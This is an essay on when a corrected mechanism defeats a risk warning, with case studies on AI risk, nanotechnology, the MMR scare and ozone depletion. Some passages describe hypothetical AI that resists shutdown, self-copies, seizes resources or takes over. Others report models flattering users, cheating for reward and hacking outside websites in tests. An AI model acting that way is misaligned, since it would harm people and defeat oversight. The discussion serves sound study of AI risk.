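# Whether a critic's technical errors invalidate the critic's risk conclusion

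## What a technical mistake can do to a warning

A warning about a technology usually consists of a claim that the technology may cause some harm and an account of how that harm would happen. People who know the technology well often find mistakes in the account. Some of these mistakes defeat the claim too, while others barely affect it. Philosophers who study argument have terms for distinguishing these cases. Here, the critic is the person who gives the warning, and the corrector is the person who points out the mistake. The critic may well work in the field, and the corrector may also think the technology is dangerous.

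The dispute over early arguments for AI risk is a current example. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving machines would come to represent their goals as utility functions, numerical scores for how good each outcome is. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, was a robot built only to play chess, which would therefore stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The AI systems now in wide use are neural networks, which developers train on text and then on tasks without writing in a utility function. Some people conclude that the old fear came from a misunderstanding of the technology. Others think the missing function matters little, because a trained network could behave in the same way without one, or could be dangerous for some other reason.

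### The mechanism and the risk conclusion

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that scores each available action by multiplying each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adding the products, then always takes the action with the highest score. For example, a delivery robot's utility function might give 10 to a parcel delivered on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. If the highway has a 60% chance of on-time delivery and a 40% chance of losing the parcel, its score is 6. If the back roads have a 40% chance of on-time delivery and a 60% chance of late delivery, their score is 6.4, so the robot takes the back roads.

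Nothing in this definition requires the numbers to exist anywhere inside the robot. An observer might find that its choices always match some such table even though its makers never wrote one. Omohundro allowed for this at the start: the first systems might have goals buried somewhere in an algorithm. He expected them to make those goals explicit later, as they began to modify themselves, and he thought the pressure to do so was the same for neural networks as for any other design. (Part of his case was the coherence argument, that agents which do not act like maximizers make choices that lose for certain. It has critics of its own.)

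In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace explains why such an agent looks dangerous. If you want things to go a certain way, you have reason to control anything that gives you leverage over them, which could mean every resource. She exempts some utility functions, such as those that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future.

The mechanism in this story is that the machine maximizes some function, so it seeks control of resources, which brings it into conflict with people who need them. The risk conclusion is the claim that advanced AI may do people great harm, whatever the reason for believing it. Someone can reject the mechanism and keep the conclusion, as Peter Salib roughly does in an essay he co-wrote, AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025). The essay grants that large language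 models do not appear to be maximizers of any kind. But it argues that newer training methods, which reward correct answers rather than imitation of people, may bring back some of the strange behavior the early writers expected. It also argues that competition between people and AI systems over scarce resources could turn violent, even if the systems had broadly human aims.

It is easier to judge whether a risk conclusion still holds after a correction if its exact wording is settled first. If a critic warns that AI may take control away from humanity and, after a correction, defends only the claim that AI may cause serious accidents, the critic has given up a good deal, even if both claims sound like "AI is dangerous".

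### Why a bad argument does not make its conclusion false

Suppose a neighbor warns you not to eat some wild mushrooms because they grew beside rusty iron, which the neighbor believes makes mushrooms poisonous. A botanist tells you that iron doesn't do this. If you then conclude that the mushrooms are safe, you commit the argument from fallacy, which is inferring that a claim is false because someone argued for it badly. People often reach true conclusions through bad arguments, and these mushrooms may be deadly for reasons unrelated to iron.

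This is a weak defense of the neighbor. If the iron was the neighbor's only argument, the warning now adds nothing to what you already knew. You still have reason to avoid the mushrooms, but only because you already knew that some wild mushrooms kill people. If the neighbor had said the same about carrots, the same correction would have left you with no reason to avoid them. "You haven't proved it false" is also true of the carrot warning and of many other claims that nobody has a good argument for, so a critic who can say only that gives you little reason to believe the warning.

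### Undercutting and rebutting

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock observes that most good reasoning is defeasible, meaning that it justifies a conclusion that later information may force you to withdraw. He calls that information a defeater, and his distinction between two kinds sorts these cases. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion without giving a reason to think the conclusion false.

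His example involves swans. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white. If you have seen a great many swans and every one was white, your observations rebut Herbert's claim because they are evidence for the opposite. If Simon, whom you trust, tells you instead that Herbert is incompetent, you should withdraw the belief you took from Herbert. But you have no new reason to deny it, because Simon has told you nothing about swans and an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. Simon's remark is about a speaker, whereas a technical correction is usually about a step in the reasoning, but both remove the support that a reason gave to a claim.

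What you should believe after an undercutting correction depends on your other evidence. In Pollock's example, once Simon has discredited Herbert, you can again conclude that all swans are white, because the white swans you saw earlier still support that conclusion. Similarly, if a technology has a long record of harmless use, a correction that removes the critic's argument lets you rely on that record again. If the technology is new and has no such record, the correction leaves you where you were before the critic spoke, which may be not knowing whether it is safe.

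People who correct technical errors in the AI dispute use both kinds of defeater. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges two standard arguments for the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. One is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and the other is that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The paper argues that neither applies to real-world intelligence because of the frame problem, a limit on how well a computation can work out which of the countless facts about the world are relevant to what it is doing. As stated, this is an undercutting objection. If it succeeds, it removes two reasons for the fear but doesn't show that AI is safe.

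In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) come closer to a rebuttal. They put the same questions to language models from 2025, at least 30 times each in most of the experiments, and split the models' errors into a part that stayed the same from run to run and a part that varied. The varying share grew as the models reasoned longer. From this and related results, they predict that AI failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents and are less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against the early mechanism, but much weaker evidence against a broader risk conclusion, since industrial accidents also do harm. The study also measures the varying share of errors, not the total number, so a model can make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them varies from run to run.

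A correction to a critic's technical claim can also be wrong. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether the value a language model placed on a gamble matched the probability-weighted average of the values it placed on the possible outcomes, as it would for an expected utility maximizer. The mismatch shrank as the models got larger, although nobody had written a utility function into any of them. This result is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding, because they measured errors on tasks, while the gambles test a model's comparisons between outcomes. Still, anyone who says that trained networks are nothing like maximizers has to explain the shrinking mismatch.

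### Linked and convergent reasons

A critic usually gives several reasons for a conclusion, and how much a correction weakens that conclusion depends on how the reasons combine. According to Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, Stephen Thomas, who wrote a textbook on practical reasoning, introduced the standard terms "linked" and "convergent" in 1977. Linked premises support a conclusion only when taken together, while convergent reasons each support it separately.

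Freeman (1998), in *Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective*, illustrates the difference between linked and convergent arguments with two arguments against the death penalty. The linked argument has two premises: capital punishment signals that brutality is an option for the state, and brutality must never be an option for the state. If some method of execution turned out not to be brutal, the second premise alone would give you hardly any reason to oppose that method. The convergent argument has four premises: no evidence shows that executions deter murder, they do not bring the victim back, a wrongful execution is irreversible, and executions signal that the state may be brutal. Good evidence of deterrence would weaken this case, but the other three reasons would still count. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* explains that Douglas Walton saw this as the practical value of the distinction,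 since you can concede one of several convergent arguments and carry on, but not a linked premise.

The steps of a single mechanism are normally linked, because the harm occurs only if every step does. Separate mechanisms that lead to the same harm converge, so each supports the risk conclusion independently. So showing that one step is wrong will often refute that mechanism, but whether the risk conclusion still has support depends on whether the critic gave another mechanism.

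Refuting one linked premise usually defeats an argument, but not always. Hitchcock gives an example that concludes there is no life on Mars from three premises: life on Mars would put its atmosphere in an unstable equilibrium, the atmosphere is not in one, and Mars is an asteroid. The last premise is false, but the argument is exactly as strong without it. He advises anyone who has refuted one linked premise to check whether the argument has actually failed.

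It can also be unclear which structure an argument has. In *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, Yu (2025) gives the example of concluding that someone has been swimming because their swimsuit is wet and their hair is plastered down. You can reasonably read those as two separate signs or as one combined sign. Yu thinks the existing methods for telling the two structures apart are inadequate and proposes a new one. Critics seldom mark which of their reasons depend on which, so I expect this ambiguity to matter in practice. A corrector can read a warning's reasons as depending on each other while its defenders read the same reasons as independent.

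Even when reasons are clearly convergent, people disagree about how much losing one weakens the conclusion. Hitchcock describes a formula from the argumentation theorist Marcin Selinger that scores a claim's acceptability from 0 to 1, with ½ as neutral. Two independent arguments that would each bring a claim to ¾ together bring it to ⅞, so if one fails, the claim drops back to ¾. Pollock doubted that independent arguments add up, and held that a conclusion is only as well supported as its strongest surviving argument makes it. On his view the claim was at ¾ all along, so losing one of two equal arguments changes nothing. Hitchcock sees no compelling way to settle this. The disagreement is fairly minor for a critic with two good, independent mechanisms, since on either view the warning still has support after one is refuted.

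### Load-bearing and incidental errors

The term "load-bearing" comes from planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar describes a method, first developed for the military, of finding the assumptions that a plan's success depends on most. If you plan a romantic dinner, the assumption that your guest is free that evening is load-bearing. Good weather for a table on the patio matters less, since you can move indoors. Dewar separates how much a plan depends on an assumption from how likely the assumption is to fail. If the dinner is for your spouse's birthday, the assumption that they are free is just as load-bearing, but it is unlikely to fail.

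An error in a warning is load-bearing if correcting it removes or greatly reduces the support for the risk conclusion. It is incidental if correcting it leaves that support about the same. Many errors fall somewhere in between.

A technical mistake undermines a warning when the warning depends on it, however foolish or understandable the mistake was. In the mushroom case, the warning depended on the false belief about iron because the neighbor had no other reason for it. If the neighbor had also correctly recognized the mushrooms as death caps, the belief about iron would still have been false, but the warning would not have depended on it. In the AI case, much depends on whether the early writers' arguments required a utility function to be written into the machine or only required the machine to behave as if it had one.

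People who argue about corrected warnings tend to hold one of three views. Some think a warning is worth no more than the mechanism it describes, so if the mechanism is wrong, people should drop the warning until somebody supplies a better one. Others think a warning can still be worth taking seriously when its mechanism is wrong, because the critic may have noticed a real danger and explained it badly, or may have other reasons that the correction doesn't affect. A third group thinks a correction removes a reason for fear, but anyone who then calls the technology safe needs separate evidence.

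## The view that a warning falls with its mechanism

The view that a warning is only as credible as its proposed mechanism is most persuasive for harms that have not happened yet. If a drug has already made people ill, a regulator can withdraw it without knowing how it does the damage, because the sick patients are the evidence. When a harm would be the first of its kind, there are no earlier cases to serve as evidence, so the warning depends on the critic's account of how the harm would happen. If that account is wrong, people who hold this view think everyone should return to what they believed before the warning.

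### Warnings without a record of harm

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do. The second is to reason from a theory that both sides trust. Asteroid forecasters combine these two methods by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the large ones that nobody has seen. The third is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing unless one of the other methods supports it.

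They think there are no useful past cases of human extinction from AI and no theory of it nearly as good as the physics of asteroids, so only guesses remain. Guesses varied a lot in a 2022 forecasting tournament, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, meaning someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.

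Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecasting record can't realistically show that someone's judgment about rare disasters deserves trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster scores better. So a person could exaggerate rare disasters for a whole career without anyone being able to show it from the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in policy, but they do not claim that the risk is zero. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence to go on, though he thinks analysts have better tools for that situation than asking experts for a probability.

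Suppose you think there is a one in a thousand chance that a new cleaning solvent damages people's kidneys. A chemist shows you a reaction by which it could, and you raise your estimate to one in ten. Then a second chemist points out that the reaction needs an enzyme that people don't have. On this view, you should return to your earlier estimate of one in a thousand. If you stay at one in ten, or settle at one in fifty because the story was so vivid, you are letting an argument you know is wrong still affect your estimate.

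You can give a starting estimate of a solvent's risk because chemists have tested many other solvents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against high estimates of AI risk by pointing to the lack of past cases, but that lack also makes a low estimate hard to defend.

Holders of this view also object to critics who keep their conclusion whatever happens to their arguments. Suppose a critic says a dam will collapse because its concrete is bad. Engineers test the concrete and find it sound. The critic then blames the foundations, which are also sound, and then earthquakes, though the region has none. If the critic is as sure at the end as at the start, the belief never depended on any of those reasons, and it is no evidence about the dam. A critic may find a second argument after losing the first, but someone whose belief depended on the concrete should have become less confident when the tests came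 back.

### Drexler's self-replicating nanomachines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave one of the best-known warnings of this kind in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined molecular assemblers, tiny devices that would build things by putting molecules together with atomic precision. Some could copy themselves, and Drexler warned that such replicators could threaten life on Earth. The fear that they would escape and multiply without limit became known as "grey goo".

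Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He reasoned that to control a chemical reaction, a device would have to hold every atom involved with its own tiny finger. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", a line that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes in order to dispute it.

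If Smalley was right that the replicators Drexler described cannot exist, then they cannot escape, whatever else Drexler got right or wrong. In Pollock's terms, Smalley's objection would rebut the warning about replicators as well as undercut it, because the mechanism and the feared harm both require the same impossible device.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the two men's exchange in a chemistry magazine. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no fingers and didn't need them. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay attached to their neighbors without being held. Smalley took this to mean that the assembler would use something like an enzyme, one of the proteins that carry out reactions in living cells. In that case, he said, it could do precise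 chemistry, but only in water, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. He said a version that worked without water would need chemistry that nobody had discovered.

Drexler answered that he had in mind a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning arms, and no enzymes. If pushing two molecules together gave the wrong product, the designer would choose other molecules or conditions. Smalley thought very few reactions would work this way, and he ended by telling Drexler that there would be "no such monster" as his self-replicating nanobot.

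Smalley's first objection was to a design that Drexler said he had never proposed. His second was a serious challenge to show that the chemistry could work, but not a proof that it couldn't. In 2004 The New Atlantis judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. Anyone who dropped the fear because a Nobel laureate had called the machines impossible was relying on a claim that was still in dispute.

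The more damaging correction came from Drexler himself. In a 2004 paper, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers would not need free-roaming replicators. Drexler (2004) summarized the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that non-replicating systems would be simpler and more efficient. In the original story, the accident happens to people who are building replicators for some useful purpose. If a fixed factory does the job better, nobody has a commercial reason to build free-roaming replicators. Someone could still try to build one deliberately, and the paper's main point does not rule that out.

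Drexler still thought the technology posed risks. He complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition, and in the exchange with Smalley he had compared a country's failure to develop molecular manufacturing to unilateral disarmament. People who hold that a warning falls with its mechanism can accept this, because the warning about an arms race has a different mechanism from the warning about runaway accidents and can still be judged on its own after the accident mechanism, and the warning based on it, lost most of their support.

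### The MMR vaccine and autism

In 1998 the *Lancet* published a report by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms, eight of whom had autism. According to *Vaccine Safety*, a review of common myths, they proposed that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) inflames the gut, and that proteins then pass from the gut into the blood and inflame the brain.

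The evidence was thin even before anyone discovered misconduct. Wakefield's team made no proper comparison with unvaccinated children. Only timing connected the vaccine to autism, and signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children get the shot anyway. The symptoms also came in the wrong order, since in all eight autism cases the bowel symptoms began after the autism did.

Later investigation discredited the remaining evidence. According to *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder*, three of the 12 children had never been diagnosed with autism, and children the report described as developing normally before the vaccine had already shown problems. A lawyer who hoped to sue the vaccine's manufacturers had paid Wakefield. According to *Vaccine Myth-Buster*, ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the report's interpretation. The *Lancet*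 retracted the report in 2010.

At that point the claim had about as much support as the claim that learning to walk, which happens at around the same age, causes autism. This sort of case fits the view best, and someone who went back to their earlier belief in 2010 would have been right.

Researchers nevertheless tested the conclusion directly, both before and after the retraction. One of the largest studies, *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019), followed 657,461 children born in Denmark from 1999 through 2010, of whom 6,517 received an autism diagnosis. It compared the rates of diagnosis in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, adjusting for factors such as age, sex and whether a sibling had autism. The ratio of the vaccinated rate to the unvaccinated rate was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02, so the data fit anything from a 15% lower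 rate among vaccinated children to a 2% higher one.

A study like this does not depend on the gut mechanism, because if the vaccine caused much autism by any route, vaccinated children should have had more of it. Hviid and colleagues also tested the fallback claim that the vaccine harms only children who are already susceptible, and found no consistent increase among children with autistic siblings or other risk factors. They relied on national registries and did not review individual medical charts.

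A known weakness of such studies is that parents who worry about a child's development may delay the vaccine, so the groups differ from the start. A newer study of over 2.5 million children tried to address this by looking more closely at when each child got the shot. It found no link between vaccination before age two and autism, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*.

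The claim has survived all of this. When President Donald Trump signed an order on childhood vaccines in August 2026, he suggested that splitting the combined shot would reduce the number of children with autism. *Trump's False MMR Vaccine Claims* (McDonald, 2026) found no evidence for this. CBS News reported in *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s own research had not yet found evidence of a link either. Keeping a warning alive like this does harm. The 1998 report may have done more than anything else to lower vaccination rates and bring measles back to countries that had eliminated it.

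### Language models and the AI warning

Some people think language models have discredited the AI warning in roughly the way the investigators discredited Wakefield's. The bluntest version is a post on LessWrong, a forum where people worked out much of the early case for AI risk. The post consists only of its title, *LLMs have almost completely negated the original reasons people had to believe in "AI Risk"*.

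A fuller version comes from a newsletter writer who signs as Sam and from Andrew Brown, who builds on Sam's account. Before language models, the most impressive AI systems came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Sam thinks it is fair to describe what such a program learns as a kind of internal motivation. The old story about a machine that turns everything into paperclips makes sense for a program like this, because people choose the reward but not the steps the program takes to get it. But the method needed far too much data to work outside small, closed worlds such as simple video games.

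Language models learn from a different signal. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word and is adjusted according to how far the probability of the actual next word fell short of 1. This signal contains no long-term goal, so Brown (2026), in *Screaming in a windowless van*, concludes that people who expect a machine to escape in pursuit of its goal are describing the technology as it was before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. (He dates the transformer to 2016 instead of 2017, but his argument doesn't depend on the year.) He still regards AI as a threat to civilization, though not because it will become superhumanly intelligent. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, thinks the leading companies hold the old belief as an ideology that formed before the current systems existed.

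In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the more careful claim that language agents ease several problems in the older warnings. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act, and that stores its goals in ordinary sentences. They argue that the developer therefore doesn't have to express a goal as a reward, which may turn out to reward the wrong thing. They also argue that the agent is less likely to pick up a goal in training that matches the intended one only by coincidence, and that people can read what the agent is trying to do. They think this should cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, if someone builds AI as capable as people, by about a factor of ten. Someone who started at 10% would now be at 1%, which is a large change but doesn't mean the warning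 has collapsed.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, put more weight on missing evidence than on outdated technology. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and are replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems strange goals that nobody intended, and that a sufficiently powerful system will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say a theory like this should also predict something about the systems we already have. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way.

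They compare the remaining suspicion to worrying about a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. You could invent many motives for the coworker to poison the office, but without specific evidence of a plot, you eat the cookies. They accept that AI poses risks that have already shown up on a small scale, such as flattering users or cheating on tasks to get a reward, but they reject the step from those risks to extinction.

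The cookie comparison is only partly apt. We trust the coworker in part because we know a great deal about coworkers, who very rarely poison people, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people.

### What the AI corrections have to match

Using the older cases to dismiss the AI warning invites an objection. Direct evidence eventually counted against the vaccine claim, and Smalley at least claimed to have shown that Drexler's machines were impossible. Dismissing the AI warning on similar grounds would require a proof that the dangerous kind of system cannot exist, or observations that bear on that kind of system.

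Nobody has shown that the old mechanism cannot apply to future systems. Brown comes closest, by arguing that reinforcement learning does not work in a world as large as ours. But Brown's account of next-word prediction is accurate only for the first stage of training. The newer second stage, which rewards correct answers, is itself a form of reinforcement learning, and AI Frontiers compares it to the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. Sam even thinks that the companies are working, perhaps unintentionally, to make their old assumptions true. If so, the old mechanism could become a correct description of later systems, and it would hardly matter that the belief began as an ideology.

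Some critics' warnings were never based on language models. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is about a future type of reinforcement learning agent that works more like a brain, which its author calls profoundly different from language models. A reader who accepts everything Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say about language agents would still have to decide whether anyone will build the other kind.

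Barnett and colleagues do observe that millions of people use AI every day, in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. This is evidence, but it is less direct than the Danish study. Hviid and colleagues looked at children who had received the vaccine in question, whereas the AI warning is mostly about systems stronger than the ones people have used. Relying on current use is somewhat like judging a drug's safety at a high dose from patients who took a low one, which is reasonable if the harm grows steadily with the dose but a bad idea if it appears suddenly at a higher dose.

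Much therefore depends on whether the danger would grow gradually, as Barnett and colleagues expect. They point out that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet nowhere near able to take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them. If so, each year of ordinary use makes the warning less likely to be true. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect a sharp break between systems too weak to defeat humanity and systems that would succeed if they tried. Whatever keeps the stronger systems safe would then have to work the first time, and a good record before the break would be little evidence about what comes after it.

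The models' safety record has also worsened since Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025. Sam describes how OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their best models had hacked outside websites several times during the companies' own security tests. Sam reports that some people blame careless testing, while others see early signs of models escaping control. The incidents weaken the inference from polite conversation to safe behavior, though neither explanation implies a plot against humanity.

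Barnett and colleagues have a stronger point when they ask what would count against the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behavior as weak evidence against their theory, because companies train models to be friendly, and treat the lapses as support for it. That isn't unreasonable in itself, since a lapse despite the training is more informative than friendliness the training produced. But the friendliness has to count for something, and if no behavior from today's systems could lower their confidence much, the lapses shouldn't raise it much either.

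## The view that a warning can survive a wrong mechanism

Suppose an inspector warns that an old bridge will collapse because a certain bolt is about to snap. An engineer tests the bolt and finds it sound. But the inspector had only looked at the bolt because trucks twice as heavy as the bridge was designed for now cross it every day, and an overloaded bridge can fail in many ways. The inspector was wrong about the bolt, and the bridge is still dangerous. People who think a warning can survive a wrong mechanism believe many warnings are like this. The critic notices a general feature that makes harm likely and then guesses at one way the harm could happen, so refuting the guess doesn't show that the feature is absent or harmless.

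The inspector can point to the trucks, which anyone can count and weigh without settling any question about the bolts. The critic of the dam, who kept switching reasons, had no such feature to point to.

### Results that hold across false models

The biologist Richard Levins faced a similar problem in the mathematics of animal populations, where every usable model contains assumptions that its author knows to be false, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from something real or from a simplification. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He called a result that the models agree on a robust theorem, and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

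Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives an example that amounts to a warning about pesticides. A pesticide that kills both a pest and its predators can leave you with more of the pest. In the simplest model, the pest multiplies at a rate r and its predators die at a rate m. The model also includes how easily predators catch pests (a) and how many new predators each catch produces (b). Over time the populations average r/a predators and m/(ab) pests. If a is 0.01, b is 0.1, r is 0.5 and m is 0.2, the averages are 50 predators and 200 pests. A pesticide that lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.3 changes them to 40 predators and 300 pests.

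This model is wrong in obvious ways. It has no limit on how many prey the land can feed, and it predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever. If you add a limit, the endless swings disappear, but the pesticide still shifts the balance towards the prey, even if you also allow for predators getting full. So showing that real populations do not swing forever would refute the simple model but not the warning about the pesticide.

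Levins also gave an example of a result that fails his test. In a standard equation for population growth, species that breed faster end up with smaller average populations, but adding a term for deaths from outside predators can reverse this. He thought nobody should assert such a result as a fact about animals.

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains why agreement between independent arguments can strengthen a conclusion so much. Small chances of error add up over the steps of an argument. If the chance of a mistake at each step is p, Wimsatt gives the probability that an argument of m steps contains no mistake as (1 − p)^m. With five steps and a 10% chance of error at each, that is about 59%. But if three independent arguments of this kind support the same conclusion, the chance that all three contain a mistake is only about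 7%. Wimsatt concludes, contrary to Pollock, that the result is surer than even its strongest single argument.

The calculation works only if the arguments are independent, and Wimsatt describes a case in which they were not. Biologists had built 12 models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favor a trait because it helps whole groups do better. Almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overpower selection between individuals. He went back to the models and found that every one made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weak on its own. Wimsatt calls this false agreement pseudorobustness.

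Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more basic objection by asking why agreement among models is evidence of anything if all the models are false. Weisberg replies that the agreement helps you find the part of the models that produces the result, which in the pesticide case is the way predators and prey control each other's numbers. You then need separate evidence that real populations work that way. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, is more skeptical and contrasts models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, you probably weigh 300 pounds, because your weight causes each reading, but no similar connection exists between a fact about the world and the models that happen to imply it.

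I think Harris is right about this, and it limits how much a critic gains by imagining many routes to the same disaster. Ten such routes are weak evidence if nobody has checked whether the feature they share is present. If people have checked and found it, as they can with the trucks, the failure of one route should not worry the critic much. Recent AI arguments that drop the utility maximizer and rely on some broader feature of capable systems also need someone to check that the feature is present.

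### The ozone warning

The best historical case for this view is the warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put into spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners because they hardly react with anything. Rain does not dissolve CFCs, ordinary sunlight passes through them, and nothing in the lower air breaks them down. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a calculation that the gases would last 40 to 150 years, until they drifted up to the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light would split them and free chlorine atoms. Ozone in the stratosphere, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground and cause skin cancer.

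They proposed that the chlorine would destroy ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a lone oxygen atom, the chlorine is freed to destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper did not give a percentage for the ozone loss. Later accounts of their early forecasts range from 7–13% over a century in Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) to an eventual 20–30% in the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986).

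The critics found the first serious mistake themselves. Rowland and Molina recall in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001) that they had assumed the stratosphere would contain too little chlorine nitrate to matter. This compound holds chlorine in a form that does not attack ozone. When they made some, they found that it would last long enough to build up. The US National Academy of Sciences had to delay a report on CFCs, due in April 1976, by about six months. The report accepted the basic chemistry, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans.

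The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss then rose and fell. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, gives 7.5% for the 1976 report and 16.5% for the 1979 one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*, from March 1984, gives 5–9% for 1982 and 2–4% for 1984. According to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980), NASA had estimated with 95% probability that the loss would be between 7.5% and 29.8%. By 1984 the Academy's estimate had dropped below that range. NASA had allowed for uncertainty in the chemistry it knew about, but not for reactions that nobody had put in the models.

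Part of the fall came from better measurements of reaction rates, most of which happened to lower the predicted loss. Modelers also began to include other gases that people were adding to the air, such as carbon dioxide and methane, and some models now showed ozone increasing at lower altitudes. The National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, had titled its 1982 report *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction*. Its 1984 report used "changes" in the title instead of "reduction".

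A small overall loss of ozone could also hide large changes at different altitudes. The Los Angeles Times described a calculation by Donald Wuebbles, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, in which a 2% loss combined a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere with a 10% gain lower down, where there is more ozone.

Manufacturers treated the falling estimates as a reason to keep producing CFCs. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that the industry "jumped all over those low numbers". The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the drop suggested the United States had banned the spray cans "more out of fear than foresight". That was understandable, since nobody had yet measured a worldwide loss. A review of the ozone record in the files of the United Nations' environment program lists analyses by three groups, including one at the CFC maker Du Pont. All three found slight increases from 1970 to 1979, too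 small to distinguish from no change.

By 1984, someone who thought that a warning is only as good as its mechanism had good reason to worry less, though the Academy still expected some ozone loss. But the low estimates shared a problem, as Wimsatt's 12 models did. The standard models had chlorine reacting only with other gases. Molina and Rowland had noted this limitation in their own calculations in 1974, and had pointed out that chemists knew almost nothing about reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

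Rowland had long suspected that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which both store chlorine in a harmless form, would release it if they reacted together. In 1976 he, Molina and John Spencer mixed the two and found that they had already reacted when the measurement was made about five minutes later, which did not show whether the reaction was fast enough to matter. In 1984 Haruo Sato tried again in Rowland's laboratory with a faster instrument, and the chlorine nitrate was gone within a second. When Rowland's group and their collaborators added this reaction to a model, the predicted eventual ozone loss rose from 4% to 32%. Nobody had evidence yet that the reaction happened in the atmosphere.

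### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported their measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. In the 1960s the average amount of ozone overhead in October had been 300 to 320 Dobson units, the standard measure, which is about the world average. By 1984 it was below 200. Farman's team had at first suspected their instruments, partly because they had heard of nothing unusual from NASA, whose satellite was measuring ozone over the same region. NASA had programmed its system to flag extremely low readings and set them aside for checking. When NASA's scientists checked those readings, they found that the loss covered an area larger than the United States.

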